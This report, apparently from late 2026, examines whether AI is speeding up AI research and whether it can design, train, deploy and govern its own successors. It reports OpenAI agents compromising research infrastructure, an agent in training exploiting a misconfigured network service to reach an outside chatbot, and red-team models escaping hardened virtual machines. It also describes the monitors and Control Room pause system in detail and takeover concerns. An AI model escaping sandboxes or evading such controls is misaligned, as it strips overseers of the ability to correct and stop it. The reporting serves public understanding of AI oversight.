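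Anthropic added that doubling its progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. That would be a gain of about 40 times, whereas Redwood's formula requires only 5.3 times. The most likely explanation is that employees were estimating how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. Those tasks include many they wouldn't have attempted without it, so the poll probably measured something much weaker than a fourfold speed-up of everybody's work.

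### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

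The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy makes 2 a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now met the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

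### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. Suppose the pace has doubled. Without AI, Anthropic's models would be improving at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the total speed-up is 1.3 times, the same 80 per cent share means that AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and if it is 3 times, about 2.1 times as fast.

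This also shows that METR's figure and Anthropic's can both be right. METR compared today's pace with the past pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be today without AI. A company can be improving its models twice as fast as before even if AI did not cause all of the increase.

Most of the evidence for the 80 per cent figure is not public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not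 agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The speedup could also have happened without AI doing the research. nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 doubling happened at OpenAI and not at Anthropic. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, by about the same factor, and this is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic could just have been later to benefit from large-scale training for reasoning.

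This is the best of the alternative explanations, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that doesn't count against this explanation, because OpenAI's lasted too. A second speed-up at OpenAI would be much harder to explain this way, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models. Its researchers now use agents heavily, so if agents strongly speed up progress, OpenAI's scores should start rising faster again.

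Cotra accepts METR's conclusion and estimates how much AI would have to be helping. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling its pace through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the required speed-up may have reached about 10 times.

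Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain reported in Anthropic's October polls. The agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the calculation assumes that AI has roughly doubled progress and works out how large the gain would have to be for that to be true. The polls are therefore the only direct evidence that the gain is that large, and people have overestimated such gains before.

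Higher scores also may not mean that AI has improved equally fast at real research. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete in the company's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmark scores would predict. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

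Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, by a factor that could easily be 1.5 or 2. AI is probably now a substantial cause, since researchers can try many more ideas than before and METR could rule out faster growth in training compute. The 80 per cent figure is an informed guess by people who saw evidence that isn't public.

### Why a doubled pace may not keep rising

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. If a company's scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 29, they could keep rising by 29 indefinitely. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI after 2024. Self-sustaining acceleration requires yearly gains that keep growing without extra staff or chips, and Anthropic was still adding both. METR ruled out only *faster growth* in training compute.

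By Cotra's calculation, progress would gradually slow down again if AI kept speeding up researchers tenfold while ideas got harder to find. But if each new model speeds up researchers by a larger factor than the last, Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps to judge which is more likely. More capable models have to provide more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort, and more effort has to produce more capable models. Davidson thinks the assessment provides strong new evidence about the first step, because AI seems to be giving Anthropic far more useful labour than he would have expected from two years of progress.

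Even taken at face value, the polls don't show that this step is strong enough. If an AECI point is worth about the same as an ECI point, Anthropic gained about 17 points between the March and October polls. At the rough threshold of 15 per cent per point, research effort would have had to grow more than tenfold over that period. The reported gain in people's output only tripled, from 4 times to 12 times.

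The evidence on the second step is weaker. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. But Davidson finds more moderate versions plausible, in which a shortage of compute stops the acceleration only when progress reaches several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test those versions. It also doesn't test whether many better algorithms pay off only at larger scale.

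On the third step, Davidson sees slight reason to think that effort produces more progress than he had assumed, since some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably came from progress getting easier. Overall, he thinks the assessment makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that "it could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottlenecks likely to appear in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

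## Who trains, releases and governs the next model

Nearly all the evidence so far is about designing a model, and much less is public about who decides to train one, releases it and sets its limits. OpenAI has published the most, largely because it stopped some of its training in 2026 and had to explain why. That September, it wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

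### A pause and what happened to the chips

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models practise on tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

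People at OpenAI can stop a run and will accept delays to do it. The announcement doesn't name the person who gave the order. OODA Loop describes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as responsible for building the company's technology, but that doesn't establish who has to approve a particular run.

OpenAI also published figures for what happened when it restricted a single model. On 7 August it found early signs that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it required the model to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the loss. For these percentages to be consistent, the other models must already have had about three times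 as much computing power as Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The figures cover one week and only reinforcement learning, but they weaken the case for relying on human approval to slow an intelligence explosion. Researchers who can't use their chips on one model will use them on another. The chip count may understate the harm to the research, since experiments on weaker models may be less useful, but OpenAI gives no measure of that.

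People also control how much compute is available. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that humans still oversee the infrastructure for training frontier models. It also described Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by leading researchers who left Google. The company aims to automate machine-learning research and plans to have its system improve its own AI designs first. Google is supplying computing power, and venture capital firms are leading the funding. Even if the system works, it will need these backers to keep paying for chips. Google's agents reportedly control part of the compute for developing Gemini, but an agent that schedules work within a budget depends on whoever sets the budget.

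### What AI does during a run

AI already does much of the monitoring of AI models. At OpenAI, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These check the model's actions, and whatever reasoning is available, for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

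In September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts, though this one may have had a lower priority. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, the second pause that year, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

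By November, OpenAI could stop a model much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Some of those decisions no longer need a person. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. To pause a job, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the software that handles generation requests refuses the job's next one. If Control Room breaks down, that software refuses all generation requests until Control Room is working again.

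This is the clearest public example of AI holding real power over training. The system can stop a job without asking anyone, but it doesn't manage the training, because people at OpenAI chose the conditions for stopping. No company has publicly described an AI system that can start or enlarge a frontier run on its own authority. It makes sense that stopping came first, because a mistaken stop may waste a few hours of computing, while a mistaken start could waste millions of dollars or release a dangerous model.

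AI also does much of the ordinary work of training. Reward models are AI systems that score another model's outputs, which influences the behaviour that training strengthens. OpenAI has been improving its own reward models so that they detect unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. According to a company statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. At Anthropic, Claude has traced a fault that was crashing training jobs, and in an experiment one Claude model post-trained an early version of another. There are public examples of AI doing many of the jobs in training, but none of AI doing all of them unaided from the start of a frontier run to the end.

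Some of the evidence for restarting came from AI models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new offline training environment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. The same day, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

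### Approving internal use and public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage.

Internal deployment is the step that matters most for successor-building, because staff then start using the model in their everyday work. The model can now reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests how well the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by recreating past sessions with its coding agent. OpenAI runs further tests for public release, and outside organisations help test the most capable models.

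Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, people at several levels decide what safeguards a model needs. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Astra is the best-documented case of the process. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. By September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself set the threshold and judged when the safeguards were good enough, so outsiders have little to check the decision against.

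### Who writes the rules for models

Governing a model includes setting rules for how it should behave. People still do most of the writing, though AI has begun to help. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how Claude should act, has human authors but credits Claude models with feedback and some first-draft text.

AI has a bigger part in enforcing rules. OpenAI normally requires staff who use its coding agent to turn on an automatic reviewer, which refers actions that look risky back to the user. Anthropic's automated code reviewer has a similar role. After releasing a model publicly, OpenAI uses both agents and people to look for customers who are misusing it. People still decide harder questions. For example, if staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

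AI can gain a lot of influence over its successors without formal authority. Suppose a model drafts some of the rules for its successor, a reward model scores how well the successor follows them, and a third model checks it for bad behaviour. A person might approve every stage and still get nearly all their information about the successor from AI. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight.

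### Deciding that a model is below a threshold

AI companies also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found that these commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before suitable protections are ready. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at "Critical". In AI self-improvement, one of the areas it covers, a model reaches High when it is roughly as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

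A threshold is only useful if the company can tell whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

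The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50 per cent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have answered "unlikely", although 40 per cent is far above the very low risk that Anthropic wanted to establish. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

Anthropic's original report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but five of the 16 gave some other answer at first, and one of those five never directly answered the question. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of these conversations. The procedure was still lopsided, because Anthropic gave these five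 a chance to lower their assessments but did not go back to the people whose answers were already low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. The record of public use is strong evidence, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

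Anthropic's later practice was more demanding. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's threshold definitions were more detailed by August. One threshold is now a doubling of the pace of progress, which addresses METR's objection about acceleration short of full automation. Measuring pace also draws on much more evidence than 16 opinions. But Anthropic still judges for itself whether it has reached the threshold, and in August its central estimate was just below it.

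Outside reviewers can criticise such a judgement, but they can't overrule it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report, but it didn't use that right and removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several developers and didn't need their approval, but METR describes the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

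OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a stricter rule for training, under which a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. AI could probably assemble much of the evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough.

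### What AI can't do and what people won't hand over

People still do some steps themselves because AI does them badly. In tests, agents have been poor at recognising when a project needs a new direction, and at OpenAI they have often needed help partway through longer tasks. Both weaknesses should lessen as models improve.

Other steps stay with people by choice. OpenAI says that it aims to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and that going further must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic decisions. The law also limits this choice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out practices for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, and these practices apply however capable a model is.

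A human signature on a release decision is weak evidence that AI couldn't have made the decision. Suppose two companies each ask a model whether to release its successor. The directors of one get useless advice and ignore it, while the directors of the other get excellent advice and have followed it every time. Both companies could truthfully report that people make the final decision.

Researchers could try to tell the two situations apart by giving a model the evidence that a committee had before a past decision, much as Anthropic did with moments from its research sessions. But companies make few decisions this large, and often nobody knows the right answer even afterward. For example, nobody knows whether two weeks was the right length for OpenAI's pause.

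No public case shows AI holding final authority over whether to train a frontier model, whether to release it or what rules it must follow. This is reasonable evidence of how companies work today, but a company could delegate more than it discloses. Chan and colleagues point out that mandatory reporting doesn't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research. They want developers to report how they decide to expand internal deployment and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

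Both kinds of human step prevent AI systems from building their successors entirely on their own, but they could disappear at very different speeds. Automating a step that models can't yet do takes a better model, whereas managers can automate a step they have kept for people by choice as soon as they change their minds. Competition gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a company pausing alone would mainly change which developer leads.

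## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

Some researchers at AI companies have said when they expect AI to do their jobs. Their forecasts may draw on models and experiments that outsiders don't see, but it is hard to tell how much they reflect that evidence and how much they reflect the views of the people around them.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. Seven of the 25 had published on the subject, eight came through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

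Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same route, in which AI gets very good at coding, takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. In 16 interviews, researchers gave technical reasons for doubting that growth would be explosive. Eleven interviewees raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

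Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of current methods. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change. Company staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, while a PhD student said raising it in academia could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

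Both sides had explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Some company staff also said that people who already believe in fast progress tend to leave academia for the companies. Each of these explanations could account for the split, and 25 interviews can't separate their effects.

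The counts are also rough. Field alone developed the categories, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the comparisons between groups. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models internal, but in their detailed results, only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. The interviewees were also discussing a broad category, AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Today's agents already meet that description, so researchers who agreed that such systems were coming did not necessarily expect AI to build its successors entirely by itself.

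### A threefold speed-up before 2029

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) gives probabilities from a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting tournaments.

METR asked about effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold. The experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

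METR then asked participants to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The two groups' medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so their earlier disagreement had mostly been about whether AI would get that far. Supposing that AI beat people at day-long research tasks hardly changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected it. All these medians are fragile. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind can shift it a lot.

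METR does not appear to have repeated the survey. The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027, so progress would have to average three times the 2018–2024 pace over 2027 and 2028. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 would not be enough, and METR measured it against a different baseline.

The nearest thing to an update is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a much larger panel. Experts questioned in April and May gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100, and their median date if it did was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AI could automate AI research long before it met this demanding definition. Still,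 someone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 would be unlikely to expect AGI as late as 2050, so the typical expert on the panel probably didn't expect an explosion this decade.

### Clark's 60 per cent

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* in May 2026 that there was "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He defined this as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model below the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

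Clark relied mainly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can use a paper's code to reproduce its results, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in 16 months. Clark conceded that every benchmark has flaws and argued from the overall trend. He also noted that AI agents can now manage other agents, and that investors are putting large sums into automating AI research. One start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million to automate such research.

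He was confident that AI could already automate most, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but not that it could automate research. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, though like Anthropic he doubted that it needed to. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens the worry about its creativity. But as Clark warned, mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI.

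The words "could plausibly" make the forecast easier to fulfil. Clark was predicting an ability, which a company could have without using it. The forecast would also be hard to disprove at the end of 2028 if no company had let a system try.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before Clark's deadline. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set a goal it has only a modest chance of reaching. OpenAI did say it met its research-intern goal on time, but it relied on its own measurements. It also intends the automated researcher to work under human supervision, so even complete success wouldn't mean that an AI system was building its successor on its own.

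### What 22 authors could agree on

Clark also co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They agree that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that this could cause an intelligence explosion. They don't give a probability. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

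The paper comes closest to giving a date in a tentative extrapolation that has AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolation assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months. The horizon would need between four and five doublings to grow from roughly 40 hours in autumn 2026 to 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. That would take until around the start of 2028 at three months per doubling, or until mid-2029 at the older pace of seven months. Both dates refer to a 50 per cent success rate on well-specified tasks.

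Agreement among people from rival companies and universities carries more weight than one employee's forecast. But the authors mainly agreed that governments should prepare because so much is at stake, so someone who put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent could have signed the paper.

### The rush to 2027

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35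 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4 per cent. They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent rise in Anthropic's index of automated tasks put the arrival of a superhuman researcher in late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity put it in mid-2028. Both dates depend on how reliable the company's figures are.

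In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he said, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

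Davidson thinks METR's report is stronger evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### The doubters

Thorstad's philosophical objections concern growth in general, while the sceptics of late 2026 mostly dispute how to interpret the new evidence. Salvaggio objects to the word "self" in recursive self-improvement. Any loop needs a signal for deciding which changes to keep, and each automated signal replaces human judgement for a particular task. Salvaggio argues that a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every part of itself. AI has improved most at tasks where programs can check the answers, such as coding, but this doesn't show that it has improved at everything else needed to build a successor.

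Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He expects agents that are copies of one model to converge on the same tasks and ideas without outside variety, because they share the same training. This is a good argument against fully closed loops, but a weaker one against loops where people add outside data and checks. Salvaggio would be wrong if a closed group of agents kept finding new approaches to questions that have no checkable answers.

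Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later grew uneasy about what people were concluding from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research at Anthropic provides no evidence about whether automated researchers could quickly build AI that is expert at everything. He finds it plausible that a bottleneck would slow that step, such as the time needed to collect data from other fields. If AI research is automated in 2027, Lifland and colleagues think AI that outperforms top experts in nearly every field could follow within months, while Tadepalli thinks it probably won't arrive that year.

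Tadepalli also questions the cause of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but he thinks compute for *experiments* is a likely driver. If he is right, progress should slow when the supply of chips for experiments grows more slowly, even as the agents improve. People who expect a software-driven explosion think better agents will make up for the slower growth in chips.

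In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical of a fast takeoff, consistent with his comparison of benchmarks and companies' own work.

### Why the forecasts carry limited weight

Many of these opinions are not independent. Lifland and colleagues, Patel, Christiano and Cotra were all responding in November to the same METR report, which had most of its best evidence redacted. If METR overestimated the speed-up, all of them are probably overconfident for the same reason. Clark and Davidson also both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

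People also spend time with others who share their views. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work at the leading laboratories, but in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) he argues that San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies every worry. He recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Money may matter as well. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's report appeared. That is a reason to be cautious about Clark's forecast, though it doesn't explain why academics with no stake in Anthropic hold similar views.

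The forecasts also describe different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | Two years of progress at three times the 2018–2024 pace | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | The same | Before 2029 | 8% |
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human researchers | During 2027 | "Likely" |
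| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI | Before 2100, median 2050 | 80% |

Clark could be right even if the event in METR's question does not happen, for instance if the first capable system appeared in December 2028. The same person could also answer 20 per cent to METR's question and 60 per cent to Clark's without contradiction.

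Forecasts can change quickly too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, the group reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had become only slightly earlier. Three months later, its forecast jumped to 2027. New evidence could move the dates just as far in either direction.

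### Predictions that have come due

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts surveyed in late 2025 predicted a top score of 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five problems. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the longest task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

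In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50 per cent time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* why this was too low. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra was reportedly completing tasks that take a person a working week. A company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues had guessed that 40 hours was five doublings away and assumed a doubling every four months, which pointed to spring 2027 and now looks about half a year too late. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a median 60 per cent chance that AI would help solve one by 2040.

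Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the results of a contest with 413 entrants to predict AI's progress in 2025. Three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. But two of them did worst on the question closest to AI building AI, which was about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Both expected faster progress on it than occurred.

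Forecasters who predict benchmark results well may not predict as well what companies and governments will allow, and full successor-building depends on those decisions as well as on technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and finds that the technical predictions mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

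The current forecasts about AI building its own successor can't be fully judged yet. The only deadline that has passed is Good's, who thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. Clark expected that AI wouldn't build its own successor in 2026, and with less than a month of the year left, he looks likely to be right. The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, OpenAI's goal in March 2028, and the outcome to which Clark gave a 60 per cent chance at the end of 2028.

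## Observations that would count for or against the claim

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. To update your belief in the claim, you multiply your earlier odds by this ratio.

In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build a frontier successor without any human step. They then learn that AI writes 90 per cent of the code at a leading company. They think this had a 99 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false, because good coding tools are worth using whether or not AI can do the rest of the job. The ratio is 99/90, or 1.1, so the new odds are 1.1 to 4, and the probability they give the claim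 rises from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Suppose they learn instead that an independent auditor has confirmed that AI built a small model from start to finish with no human input. Say this confirmation was 50 per cent likely if the claim is true and 5 per cent likely if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. Their odds then go from 1:4 to 10:4, and their belief rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. Some doubt remains because a system that can build a small model may be unable to build a frontier one.

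Repeating weak evidence doesn't make it strong. If four companies each report that AI writes 90 per cent of their code, and each report multiplies the odds by 1.1, a probability of 20 per cent rises to about 27 per cent. Even that is too high, because the companies use similar tools, so the last three reports add little to the first.

### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Likeliest false positive | Who could observe it |
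|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can design a successor | AI picks a research direction by itself, and the resulting method improves a frontier-sized model | New models still need people to tell them when to change direction | AI rebuilds a published method, or reports its luckiest run | The company; outsiders for small models |
| AI can train it | AI takes a frontier run from raw data to finished model and fixes every fault | People rescue runs as often as they did a generation earlier | People had already prepared the data or settings | The company; an auditor with the logs |
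| AI can deploy it | AI decides where to use the model, and its decisions hold up as well as managers' | People keep having to reverse AI's decisions | Software rolls out a model that a person approved | The company; an auditor |
| AI can govern it | AI reviewers catch faults that testers planted, and the company lets their verdicts stand | AI reviewers approve models with planted faults | AI writes the reports, but a committee decides | The company's board; an auditor or regulator |
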